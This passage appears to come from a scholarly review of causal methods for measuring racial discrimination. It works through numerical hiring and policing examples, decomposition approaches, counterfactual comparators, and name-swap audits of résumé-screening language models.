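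The contrast between some preference and none also depends on leaving out the English speech, because respondents preferred the Hispanic candidate when the whole speech was in English. Leavitt estimates this effect of perceived ethnicity by dividing the label's effect on ratings by its effect on perceived ethnicity. This is the same correction as for recruiters who notice no racial difference between two names.

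The label changed the perceived ethnicity of about 86% of respondents, and the estimated effect among them was 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20). The average over all respondents was therefore about 0.12. An all-else-equal effect that weighted the three speeches equally would be about 0.04.

The division is valid under three conditions. The label must affect ratings only through what people perceive. Nobody can read the label backwards, taking Martin for Hispanic and Martínez for white. People whose perception of ethnicity doesn't change with the label must not change their other perceptions of the candidate either. They then contribute nothing to either effect, so the ratio is the average effect among people whose perception of ethnicity does change.

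Other researchers have also required that the label change nobody's perception of anything except ethnicity. Leavitt shows that this extra requirement does not help recover the effect and only ensures that the effect is all-else-equal. In a separate set of ratings, people judged the name Josué much more foreign than white names, so the label probably changed perceptions of more than ethnicity.

### What randomisation adds to the raw gap

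Leavitt holds that every effect in the family is causal, not descriptive. This includes the within-race effect, even though in the recruiter example it equals the raw gap of 21.5 points, which an auditor can get by counting. The two are equal only because the example assumes that random assignment produced the table's rates. Without that assumption, the same table could have a different explanation.

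Suppose half the recruiters are lenient and half are strict, and all of them ignore applicants' group. Lenient recruiters select 80% of experienced and 25% of inexperienced applicants, while strict ones select 50% and 10%. At each level of experience, the employer sends two thirds of A's files but one third of B's to lenient recruiters. The selection rates are then those in the table. For example, the rate for A's experienced applicants is ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 50 = 70%.

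| | Employer's allocation | Random allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap among experienced applicants | 10 points | 0 |
| Gap among inexperienced applicants | 5 points | 0 |
| Overall gap | 21.5 points | 14.25 points |

With random allocation, recruiters would select 65% of experienced and 17.5% of inexperienced applicants from either group. The all-else-equal effect is zero, and the within-race effect is (0.6 − 0.3) × (65 − 17.5) = 14.25 points. The raw gap overstates the within-race effect by 7.25 points because it includes a difference between the recruiters who read A's files and those who read B's. Randomisation removes that difference, so it supports the claim that the share of files these recruiters select would be 14.25 points higher if they all received A's mix of files instead of B's. An auditor's count would support this claim only with further assumptions.

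So Leavitt is right that the within-race effect is causal, but the cause is the whole file. The recruiters in this example never consider group, yet the within-race effect of group is 14.25 points. Any way of sorting the files can produce an effect like this. If 60% of applicants with surnames from A to M had experience and only 30% of the others did, the "within-alphabet" effect of surname would also be 14.25 points, but nobody would call that discrimination by surname. To treat the result for group differently, a researcher needs a reason to think that experience is part of belonging to a group but not part of having a surname from A to M. That reason has to come from a theory of the category, because the framework takes the list of relevant traits as given.

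Like a résumé experiment, this one cannot show what produced the groups' different experience.

### How constructivists could answer

Constructivists could welcome the within-race effect because it lets the category keep its social content. Leavitt notes that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann came close to it when they wrote an estimand in which the meaning of an arrest record varies with perceived race. But they presented that estimand as the one their view of race requires, not as one option among several. Constructivists could also say that the all-else-equal effect does not belong among the effects of race, since on their view it is at most the effect of a label without most of what makes the label matter. Leavitt partly agrees, and says that on the constructivist view it is the effect of membership as such.

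They could also question whether membership can stay fixed while the other traits vary. The framework assumes it can, because it pairs either race with any combination of other traits. Leavitt argues that racial membership rests on actual or presumed descent, so a white person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still white. This is plausible for the label on a file, but less so for what people perceive. In the campaign experiment, 35% of respondents perceived the Anglo candidate as Hispanic when he spoke with a native accent, against 8% when he spoke only English, although the introduction had said he was white. The accent therefore changed the ethnicity that some respondents perceived, and the average rating of 0.63 for an Anglo candidate with a native accent is partly a rating of a man they took to be Hispanic.

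Another answer concerns the weights, which record how common a trait is in each group. A common trait may not be part of what the group is, as the surname example shows. A trait that few members have can also be central to how a society treats the group. For instance, employers may suspect all members of a group of crime even though few have been to prison. Leavitt allows researchers to weight files by how typical they seem to people instead of by how common they are. That helps with stereotypes, but someone still has to decide whose idea of a typical member to use.

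The deepest disagreement is about where moral judgement enters. Leavitt argues that it may guide which effect a researcher chooses to estimate, but not the estimation itself. This supports the earlier reply to Hu's claim that what race causes depends partly on moral facts, since people with different views of group membership can agree on both the 7.25 and the 21.5 points. A constructivist could answer that these people agree only on the arithmetic and still disagree about which figure shows whether the recruiters discriminate by race. Reporting both figures, as Leavitt suggests researchers might do, at least shows them what they disagree about.

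## Withholding judgement on race as a cause and asking about changeable causes

Holland denies that race has effects, while Marcellesi, Pearl and Leavitt argue in different ways that it does. Tolbert (2024) argues in *Causal Agnosticism About Race* that it is reasonable to withhold judgement. Other researchers leave the question open because they think it is more useful to ask how much a racial disparity would shrink if a condition that policy can change, such as schooling, were the same in both groups.

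### Tolbert's two premises

The argument for agnosticism has two premises:

1. If the hypothesis that one thing causes another has many unmeasured confounders, it is reasonable to withhold judgement on it.
2. Any hypothesis that race causes some outcome has many unmeasured confounders.

The conclusion is about what we can justifiably believe given the evidence, so race could still be a cause. Tolbert supports the second premise by citing two problems, the lack of overlap between groups and the ambiguity of race as a variable.

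Overlap, also called positivity, means that both groups have members at every combination of the traits a researcher holds constant. If X stands for those traits, the condition is P(G = g | X = x) > 0 for each group g and every combination x that occurs. Severe segregation can violate it. Tolbert's examples include slavery in the American South and the caste system in India, which kept whole groups out of privileged positions. A researcher who wants to compare people in those positions would find members of only one group.

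Suppose 200 of A's 600 experienced applicants to the screening tool have been managers, and none of B's have, because local employers never promote them. The tool selects 90% of the former managers and 60% of the other experienced applicants, whatever their group. This reproduces the original table, since 180 + 240 = 420. But the records contain no former manager from B, so the tool's selection rate for such a person, r, could be anything from 0 to 100%. The gap between applicants with the same record, averaged over all 2,000 applicants, is

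0.10 × (90 − r) + 0.35 × 0 + 0.55 × 5 points,

which lies anywhere between 1.75 and 11.75. If the auditor averages over B's applicants only, however, the gap is exactly 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. None of B's applicants has been a manager, and all of them have counterparts in A. A lack of overlap therefore prevents an auditor from answering some questions about the same data but not others.

Tolbert illustrates ambiguity with total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a single cause of heart disease. It is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets could reduce total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects if one mainly reduced LDL and the other mainly reduced HDL. Race is similarly ambiguous on composite accounts such as Wasow and Sen's. In a study of US incomes, for example, the category "Black" covers both recent Nigerian immigrants,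 whom immigration policy may have selected for their education, and descendants of people enslaved in the United States. Tolbert concludes that researchers may learn the effects of the components but should withhold judgement on the effect of the composite.

### Whether these problems are confounding

Neither problem is confounding in the usual sense, because neither involves an unrecorded common cause. In the example of the managers, the employer has recorded every relevant trait, but there are no people from B with a certain history. In the case of ambiguity, it is unclear which treatment the researcher means. A trial that randomly assigned people to diets would have no confounding, but it would reveal only the effects of those diets, not one overall effect of total cholesterol. The second premise therefore does not follow from the two problems. Tolbert could repair the argument by replacing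 "unmeasured confounders" with "obstacles to estimation" in both premises, but then it would matter how often each obstacle arises.

Tolbert considers the objection that this problem need not arise often. Wealth and neighbourhood come after a person's race, so a researcher who wants to estimate the whole effect of race should not hold them constant. If the researcher holds only age and gender constant, both racial groups will have members at every combination of age and gender. Loux and Wankum (2026) support part of this objection in *Does Race have Confounders?*, which shows that mistaking common covariates for confounders of race can bias estimates of race's effects.

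Tolbert replies with the philosopher Sally Haslanger's view that societies create races by ranking groups. If so, poverty and segregation help form and maintain race, and race has causes as well as effects. This is plausible for groups but not for individual applicants. Past poverty among B's members may help explain why society treats B as a race today, but an applicant's lack of experience does not make her a member of B. Once the analyst attaches dates to the variables, the causation is no longer circular, because earlier conditions shape the category and the category then shapes her career. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* also relies on timing, noting that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race because of earlier social history.

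Tolbert also presents Haslanger's followers with a dilemma. The more thoroughly a society ranks its groups, the less overlap there is between them, so Haslanger's followers must either accept having less statistical evidence about the ranking's effects or deny that the ranking is severe. But there is other evidence besides comparisons within matched groups. A historian who finds a law against teaching enslaved people to read has good evidence about why few of them could read, even without a matched group that the law exempted. Tolbert's practical conclusion, that reducing inequality between groups would also make its causes easier to study, is more persuasive.

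Experiments avoid the overlap problem because the researcher writes the applications. A researcher can find out how recruiters treat former managers from B by sending them a manager's résumé under a name common in B, although recruiters may find such an application surprising. Some ambiguity remains, since recruiters may respond differently to Lakisha and Jamal. But the researcher can report the effect of the particular names, and withholding judgement on whether race as a whole is a cause gives no reason to doubt that distinctively Black names lowered contacts in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

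We can know that an effect exists without knowing its size. Someone who knows what LDL and HDL do knows that cholesterol affects the heart, even without knowing what a given fall in total cholesterol would do. Tolbert's argument is strongest against a single figure for "the effect of race" on income in survey data, but weak against a claim about how a specific decision-maker responds to a specific signal.

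### Records that begin with a police stop

Researchers studying whether police use force more readily against minority civilians usually have records only of people whom officers stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that comparisons within these records can severely understate discrimination if race influenced the stops. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which researchers can still study a later decision.

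Neither side needs to change anyone's race. Knox and colleagues take the encounter between an officer and a civilian as the unit of analysis, and suppose that the officer had instead encountered a comparable person of another race, at the same time and place and doing the same thing. Officers would stop someone committing an assault regardless of race, but they might stop a jaywalker only if that person belongs to a minority.

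Suppose officers meet 1,000 minority and 1,000 white civilians in comparable circumstances. In each group, 100 people are committing assault and 100 are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone committing assault but only the minority jaywalkers.

| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for assault | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 40 | 30 |
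| Stops for jaywalking | 100 | 0 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 10 | 0 |
| Force per stop | 25% | 30% |
| Force per encounter | 5% | 3% |

Officers used force against 50 minority civilians and 30 white civilians in the same number of comparable encounters. Officers still appear gentler with minority civilians when force is measured per stop, because the extra stops for jaywalking seldom involve force and so lower the minority rate.

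Gaebler and colleagues define an effect for the people in the records. Write M = 1 if an earlier decision brought a person into the records, Z for the race that the later decision-maker perceives, and Y(b) and Y(w) for the later decision if that person perceives someone as Black or white. The effect is

E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

The main condition for estimating it is "subset ignorability":

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w

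This means that, among people in the records who match on the recorded facts X, knowing a person's perceived race would not help predict what the decision would be under either perception. If both races also occur at every combination of recorded facts, the effect equals

Σₓ P(X = x | M = 1) × [E(Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1) − E(Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1)]

A researcher can therefore compare rates among people with matching records and average the differences. In the example, if the records state the offence, this comparison gives the correct result for assaults, where officers used force 10 percentage points more often against minority civilians. The comparison is impossible for jaywalking, because officers stopped no white jaywalkers. If the records omit the offence, subset ignorability fails and the comparison gives −5 points.

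Knox and colleagues prove how much the condition demands even when minority and white encounters are fully comparable before any stop. Let p be the share of minority stops that officers would have made whatever the civilian's race, and q the corresponding share of white stops. Let F be the rate at which officers would use force against civilians of a given race in each type of stop. Subset ignorability then requires

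p × F(stop anyone) + (1 − p) × F(stop only minority) = q × F(stop anyone) + (1 − q) × F(stop only white)

In the example, p is ½ and q is 1. For minority civilians, the left side is ½ × 40% + ½ × 10% = 25% and the right side is 40%, so the condition fails. If officers never stop people only because they are white, the condition holds only when officers would use force as often against jaywalkers as against people committing assaults. If minority and white encounters also differ in other unrecorded ways, the bias from those differences must exactly cancel the bias from the stops. Knox and colleagues see no reason to expect such a coincidence, and they recommend reporting the range of effects consistent with the data.

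Gaebler and colleagues mainly consider a different case, in which someone else makes the later decision, such as a prosecutor who reads the file after an arrest. On Greiner and Rubin's view of timing, the arrest is then a background fact, even if the officer discriminated. If a researcher has everything the prosecutor saw, two people with matching files are comparable, and the comparison doesn't depend on biases cancelling out.

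Suppose officers arrest everyone they stop in the example, and the prosecutor charges 80% of people arrested for assault and 20% of those arrested for jaywalking, without regard to race. The prosecutor charges 100 of the 200 minority arrestees and 80 of the 100 white ones. Among assault cases the rates are equal, as they should be for a prosecutor who ignores race. But 10% of the minority civilians in the original encounters face charges, compared with 8% of the white ones, because officers let the white jaywalkers go. Gaebler and colleagues call this wider quantity the total effect, which includes discrimination at both stages:

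E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))]

They add that the total effect has no natural starting point. A researcher could start measuring it at the arrest, the stop or the decision to patrol a neighbourhood because of who lives there. Even birth is not an obvious starting point, since discrimination may already have affected the parents.

The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. In the September version of their paper, Knox and colleagues list situations in which subset ignorability holds automatically, including those in which no unrecorded factor influences both the stop and the later decision. One example is a prosecutor who relies only on a complete file. Gaebler and colleagues concede that use of force is harder to study when one officer makes both decisions. An officer's suspicion or mood can affect both the stop and the use of force without appearing in the records. Knox and colleagues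 are therefore right to be cautious about use of force. Gaebler and colleagues' method is sound for charging decisions if the file is complete, but it can go wrong if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher never receives.

Hu argues that these statistical assumptions are also claims about how race works in policing. If an officer's report mentions "furtive movements", a researcher has to decide whether officers would describe the same movements the same way for Black and white civilians. Gaebler and colleagues want to isolate the prosecutor's contribution, so they can treat the report as given and leave any bias in it out of their estimate.

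A similar problem would arise in an audit of job offers among the 785 people the screening tool selected for interviews. If the tool had set a higher standard for B's applicants, those it selected might be stronger than the other interviewees in ways the auditor cannot see. The interviewers could then discriminate against them even if offer rates were equal.

### Equalising a changeable condition

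A training scheme can give applicants experience, though it cannot change which group they belong to. In a 2014 article, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson used interventions of this kind to interpret regressions that include race. In *Rejoinder*, their reply to Glymour and Glymour and another critic, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) explain that they meant the article to give such regressions a causal interpretation without supposing that anybody's race had changed.

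For the screening tool, let E* be a level of experience drawn at random from A's mix, and let D(E*) be the decision an applicant would get with that level. The gap then has two parts:

Reduction: P(D(E*) = 1 | G = B) − P(D = 1 | G = B)

Remaining gap: P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D(E*) = 1 | G = B)

If 60% of B's applicants had experience, as in A, and the tool kept selecting B's experienced and inexperienced applicants at its present rates, it would select 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 15 = 42% of them. The gap would shrink by 13.5 points, to 8 points.

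Neither formula contains an effect of group. Only experience changes, and G just identifies whose experience changes and whose selection rate the auditor then calculates. The auditor doesn't have to say what an applicant from B would have been like as a member of A. One version of the descriptive decomposition also gave 13.5 and 8 points, but it did not predict what would happen if B's applicants gained experience.

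That prediction depends on how experience affects selection within B. If B's experienced applicants are unusually able, and the tool also responds to ability, giving others experience will raise their selection rate by less than predicted. Suppose a scheme trains 300 of B's 700 inexperienced applicants, and the tool then selects 45% of them instead of 60%. The gap shrinks by 0.3 × (45 − 15) = 9 points, not 13.5. The calculation also assumes that the employer can hold more interviews. If the total stays at 785, some of the interviews B's applicants gain will be ones that A's applicants would otherwise have had.

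The estimated reduction from equalising experience is less fragile than the direct effect of group. When the auditor discovered that the tool used work records, the direct effect fell from 6.5 points to zero. The reduction is still 13.5 points, because experienced and inexperienced applicants in B are equally likely to have unbroken records. Work records become another condition that the auditor can consider changing.

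| Change for B's applicants | Selection rate in B | Reduction | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mix of experience | 42% | 13.5 points | 8 points |
| A's share of unbroken records at each level of experience | 35% | 6.5 points | 15 points |
| Both | 50% | 21.5 points | 0 |

The separate reductions add up to 20 points, but making both changes reduces the gap by 21.5 points because experience helps more when an applicant also has an unbroken work record. These figures therefore cannot be used to determine how much of the gap is due to experience and how much is due to work records.

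This approach also changes the meaning of a coefficient on race. The coefficient of about 7.2 points from the earlier regression approximates the 8-point gap that would remain after equalising experience. VanderWeele and Robinson emphasise that the interpretation depends on whether researchers control for socioeconomic status early or late in life. Controlling for childhood circumstances estimates the gap that would remain if children of different races started from similar positions, while controlling for adult income estimates the gap that would remain if incomes were equalised later, which may leave the consequences of unequal childhoods in place.

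John Jackson's later paper *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) develops these decompositions for health research and uses weighting to estimate them. For the screening tool, an auditor would count each experienced applicant from B as 0.6/0.3 = 2 applicants and each inexperienced one as 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The weighted number of selections is 2 × 180 + 0.57 × 105 = 420 out of 1,000, or 42% again.

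The size of the disparity still depends on which covariates researchers consider allowable to adjust for. Under *The Target Study* (2022), researchers specify these covariates, when people enroll, and who is eligible. In a study of high blood pressure, an eligible person might have a diagnosis and an established place in the health system, and the allowable covariates might be age and sex. Choosing these covariates is separate from choosing controls for confounding. In its analysis of trials, *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* balances some covariates across racial groups to define the disparity and others across treatment arms to estimate the treatment's effect on it.

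### Grant proposals at the National Institutes of Health

*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) applies VanderWeele and Robinson's method to research grants from the NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research. Reviewers gave each proposal a preliminary score, and panels then discussed only about half of them. In data from 2014 to 2016, panels discussed 56.4% of white applicants' proposals and 43.9% of Black applicants'.

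The researchers calculated what would happen if Black applicants' proposals had the same distribution of preliminary scores as white applicants' proposals in comparable settings. The remaining gap was 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 2.9. Equalising career stage, type of degree and the institution's funding level made little difference, nor did equalising the research areas and institutes the proposals went to. The method keeps each panel's discussion rate fixed, because a better score for one proposal can push another out of discussion.

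Preliminary scores unsurprisingly matter, since the agency uses them to decide which proposals to drop. The result is still informative because any reviewer could bring a dropped proposal back into the discussion, and if the assumptions hold, this later step added little to the gap. One assumption is that no unrecorded aspect of a proposal's quality affected both its score and its selection. The analysis does not establish whether the scores differed because of reviewer bias, unequal resources among applicants or something else. A funder cannot simply order reviewers to give equal scores, so Prakash and colleagues recommend looking for earlier causes that it can change.

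Prakash and colleagues also studied a change that the agency had actually made. In January 2025 it replaced separate nine-point scores for the investigator and the research environment with a single judgement of whether they were adequate, partly to reduce the influence of reputation. The researchers converted the old scores into binary judgements and recalculated which proposals panels would discuss. The gap hardly changed when they used cut-offs that reflected past discussion rates. This is a prediction from old scores, and reviewers may behave differently under the new rules, but it concerns a policy the agency can change.

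### Woodward's mechanisms

Woodward thinks changing the question helps researchers explain racial inequality as well as reduce it. The claim that race causes poverty commits researchers to unclear counterfactuals and describes a relationship that is not "autonomous", the econometric term for a relationship that continues to hold when other parts of the system change. Woodward would replace such claims with accounts of the specific racialised economic and social mechanisms that produce disadvantage.

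Suppose local employers recruit by asking their staff to recommend friends, and most of the staff belong to A. The claim that belonging to B reduces a person's chance of having experience by 30 percentage points is then true only while this practice continues. A better causal claim is that recruiting through friends keeps people from B out of jobs when most staff belong to A. This claim accounts for the 30-point gap and implies that the gap would shrink if employers advertised their vacancies.

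Woodward's criticisms resemble those of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who emphasise what race consists in. But Woodward reaches a different conclusion, arguing that causal analysis is central to reducing racial inequality. The recruitment example supports this position, because an employer can change how it advertises even if exclusion from jobs is part of what it means to belong to B.

### Supposing away the injustice

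In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) also leave race unchanged in the test they propose for algorithms. They compare two systems for sending police patrols. One predicts where crime will happen from historical records, and the other detects crimes with cameras spread evenly across the city. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and lack of investment have helped to concentrate violent crime. Loi and colleagues still think the predictive system is less fair, and that existing criteria cannot explain why. Considering a different racial make-up for a neighbourhood, for example, does not distinguish the systems, because either might then have sent fewer patrols there.

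Their test is whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. The analyst identifies the mechanism that makes the evidence informative, decides whether it is unjust and, if so, imagines a world without it. Camera footage passes because a camera would record an assault in a just society too. Historical crime records fail to the extent that past crimes predict future ones only because of segregation and its consequences. Records of thefts at a busy railway station pass because crowds would attract pickpockets in any society.

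Loi and colleagues accept Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument that nobody can change race while keeping everything else fixed, but they say the test avoids this problem by changing unjust processes instead. A critic could reply that these processes also affect everything, so a world without them is equally hard to imagine. Loi and colleagues answer that many mechanisms, such as the optics of a camera, plainly do not depend on injustice. This is convincing for cameras, but it is much harder to say how well prior convictions would predict reoffending in a society without segregation or discriminatory policing.

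The test also needs to allow for degrees. Suppose 80% of people with unbroken work records do well in the job the tool screens for, compared with 60% of others. Half of this 20-point difference comes from lost practice, and half from employers unfairly giving less training to people who return from a break. In a just society the record would still be informative, but the difference would be only 10 points. For Loi and colleagues, historical crime data fails the test because its value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and by that standard the work record fails too. Their main definition depends on whether evidence would retain its value, so it is unclear how it applies to partial cases like this one. Reporting how much of the value would remain would be better than giving a pass or a fail.

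An algorithm can pass the test and still treat groups unequally. Loi and colleagues give the example of a drug that works less well in people with diabetes, a disease that injustice has made more common in some communities. Predicting less benefit for patients with diabetes passes the test because the biological relationship would hold in a just society. Unstable housing fails if it predicts poor results only because patients without secure homes miss appointments.

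A failure matters differently depending on how an institution uses the evidence. Loi and colleagues advise caution about denying treatment to people with unstable housing, but see the same evidence as a reason to offer them transport or help with housing. An employer could similarly use interrupted work histories to decide whom to train instead of whom to reject.

### What an individual's complaint loses

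A study that equalises experience does little for an experienced applicant from B whom the screening tool rejected, because she already has the experience. The 8 points that remain after equalisation also do not show whether the tool marked her down for her group. The same 8 points would remain whether the tool used the group field directly or responded only to experience and work records, but she would be right to say that it penalised her for belonging to B only if it used the group field.

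Asking about a change to the employer's rule comes closer to her complaint. She can ask what the tool would have decided if it had treated her at the rates it uses for A's experienced applicants. In the three-line model, it would have had a 25% chance of selecting her, the same as in the earlier calculation that changed her group, because she keeps her experience in both. This question is about the employer's conduct and doesn't require imagining a different life for her. It also distinguishes the two cases above, because a tool that responds only to experience and work records has no separate rule for A.

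Yet she still needs the concept of race or group to say what is wrong with the rule, which is that it responds to membership of B. The same is true of Woodward's racialised mechanisms. Recruitment through friends excludes members of B because of who already has the jobs, and we could not explain why it excludes them in particular without mentioning the groups. If separate mechanisms in housing, schools and hiring all disadvantage B, listing them may also leave out the history that explains why they affect the same people.

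The choice of what to equalise can also direct attention away from the decision-maker. A researcher who models giving B's applicants more experience takes the employer's demand for it as fixed, even if the job hardly requires it. The method can also represent a change in that demand, but only if the researcher includes the employer's standard among the conditions that could vary.

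## What changing an input to an automated system shows

When the employer's rule is a program, an engineer can change the group field in a rejected applicant's file from B to A and run the program again. The engineer then sees both of the outcomes that define an effect, while researchers usually see only one. If the program always gives the same output for the same input and keeps no memory of the first run, any difference between the outputs is an effect of the field on the program's output for that file. Chance and confounders cannot explain the difference, because nothing else changed.

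This flip test does not show what the application would have contained if the applicant had belonged to A. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that changing a variable in the real world may also change other variables that the model uses.

The test also doesn't show what effect a field has outside the program. Suppose a model predicts better job performance for people with unbroken work records because the two were correlated in its training data. Changing the record will change the prediction even if breaks from work have no effect on performance. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) call such a response inherently associational in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. They work out when it does indicate a direct cause of the real outcome, and find that unrecorded features limit its use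 for this purpose.

### Three versions of the screening tool

Three different programs could produce the screening tool's original table. To make each program deterministic, suppose it computes a number between 0 and 1 for each applicant from other details of her application, and that these numbers are spread evenly within each type of file. The program selects an applicant if her number is below the selection rate for her type of file.

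One version of the system reads the group field and applies that group's rates from the table. Changing the field from B to A turns 30 rejections into selections among B's 300 experienced applicants and 35 among the other 700, which raises B's selection rate by 6.5 percentage points. The test also identifies those 65 people. The three-line model gives only a 25% chance that a rejected, experienced applicant from B would have been selected under A's rates, but running her file again with the field changed shows whether she is one of the 30. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, propose letting people run a limited number of such queries on their own cases.

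Another version ignores the group field and selects applicants based on experience and work records, at the rates given earlier for the four combinations. Changing the field alters none of the 2,000 decisions, yet the selection rates are still 50% for A and 28.5% for B. A vendor could truthfully report that group never affects a decision. An auditor could find the source of the difference by changing work records instead, but would have to interpret the result carefully. Marking every record in B as unbroken raises B's rate by 13 points, but it gives B's applicants better records than A's have. Giving B the same share of unbroken records as A would raise its rate by 6.5 points. If everyone in both groups had an unbroken record, the gap would shrink by 5 points, to 16.5.

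In the last version, the application has a name but no group field. Suppose half of B's applicants at each level of experience have names that are common only in B, and everyone else has a name common in both groups. The program selects 50% of experienced and 10% of inexperienced applicants with the distinctive names, and 70% and 20% of the rest. Replacing the distinctive names with names common in both groups changes 65 decisions, again 6.5 points across B. However, an auditor who wrote fictitious applications from experienced applicants and gave some of them distinctive names would find a 20-point effect, twice the 10-point gap between the two groups' real experienced applicants.

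| Audit | Program reads group | Program reads work records | Program reads names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Gap at the same experience, with B's mix | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Gap at the same experience and work record | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Change the group field in B's files | 6.5 | 0 | No field to change |
| Replace distinctive names in B's files | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Mark all of B's work records as unbroken | 0 | 13 | 0 |

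All figures are in percentage points. Comparing rates reveals a gap in every version but cannot distinguish a program that reads the group label from one that reads names. The flip tests can distinguish them if the auditor thinks to flip the right field. Flipping a group label or name does not change the 15 points associated with different experience.

### Changing one field or everything that goes with it

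Legal disputes about discrimination often turn on a comparator, a real or imagined person whose treatment the court compares with the complainant's. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish two kinds. A *ceteris paribus* comparator, meaning "all else equal", belongs to the other group but has the complainant's other traits. A *mutatis mutandis* comparator, meaning "with the necessary adjustments", has the traits the complainant would have had without the effects of her group membership. Write x for the complainant's traits, x′ for the comparator's, d for a measure of distance, ε for the largest distance that counts as similar, and g(x) for the adjusted traits:

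Ceteris paribus: d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Mutatis mutandis: d(g(x), x′) ≤ ε

Their example is a university that refused tenure to a woman with 12 publications. It also refused tenure to a man with 12, so an all-else-equal comparison finds no discrimination. But if motherhood took time from her that fathers seldom lose, it may be better to compare her with a man who had 18 publications and got tenure.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) turn the adjusted comparison into a procedure in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. In one of their examples, a bank's program rejects a loan application from a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048.

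1. Find a number k of women with salaries and balances close to hers.
2. Use a structural causal model to generate her male counterpart, who here has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852.
3. Find k men close to that counterpart.
4. Compare the two groups' rejection rates, and flag her case if the difference is statistically significant.

Ordinary situation testing skips the second step and looks for men close to the woman's actual profile.

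Alvarez and Ruggieri ran both methods on the law-student survey that Kusner and colleagues used. They simulated an admissions rule that uses only undergraduate grades and a test score, so flipping race or sex would never change its decisions. With k = 100, situation testing flagged 64 non-white applicants and the counterfactual version flagged 400. For women, the counts were 258 and 296, but with k = 25 the counterfactual version flagged slightly fewer than situation testing, 106 against 117.

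The 64 cases cannot be effects of race on the rule, because the rule always gives applicants with identical grades and scores the same decision. They have to come from small differences between people whom the method treats as similar. The 400 cases mostly reflect the causal model, which gives non-white applicants higher grades and scores in their imagined white lives. The count also depends on the size of the comparison groups, rising from 296 at k = 25 to 605 at k = 500 with the same rule and applicants.

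This dependence on neighbours also explains why Alvarez and Ruggieri find cases of apparent discrimination even when a program is counterfactually fair. The program may give the woman and her generated counterpart the same decision but treat her neighbours differently from her counterpart's. Alvarez and Ruggieri take this as a sign that the program discriminates in borderline cases, but it could also mean that some neighbours are poor matches.

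The choice of comparator can determine whether an audit of the screening tool finds a disadvantage. Suppose an experienced applicant from B has a break in her work record, and the program reads work records. The flip test changes only her group, which leaves her chance of selection at 40%, so it finds no effect. Among experienced applicants, 75% of A's have unbroken records, against 50% of B's. If everyone with an unbroken record in B would also have had one in A, half of B's experienced applicants with breaks would have had none as members of A. Their selection rate would then have been 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, so the adjusted comparison finds a 20-point disadvantage.

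Alvarez and Ruggieri present the adjusted comparator as an answer to Kohler-Hausmann because it doesn't assume that a person's other traits would stay the same, but someone still has to decide how those traits would differ. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* quotes Hu's figures for the white counterpart of Jamal, a student with a grade average of 3.7. The counterpart has 3.7 if nothing else changes, 3.9 after adjustment for the racial gap at Jamal's school, and 3.82 if he attends a mostly white school nearby and the adjustment uses the national gap. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no true causal model to discover, and treat the model as an agreed view that experts and affected people help to write. The method is therefore a reasonable way to test a program against a stated ideal of equality,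 but it gives only weak evidence about what one applicant's life would have been.

### Name swaps in language models

Large language models can screen résumés written in ordinary prose, which seldom have a field for the applicant's group. Auditors therefore change the applicant's name, as researchers did in résumé experiments on human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles matched to real US job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The models answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

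GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, returned "yes" more often for white names, by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that training models to behave acceptably reversed the bias, but they did not test this explanation, and their comparison includes only one older model.

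An average gap can hide most of the changes that a name swap produces. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two profiles in 3,643 pairs (15%). The 3.01-point gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when models summarise résumés for a later decision. In nearly one million summaries by four models, changing the name left the facts mostly stable but slightly altered the evaluative language, mainly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, these changes produced instability in both directions, which an audit of average gaps might miss.

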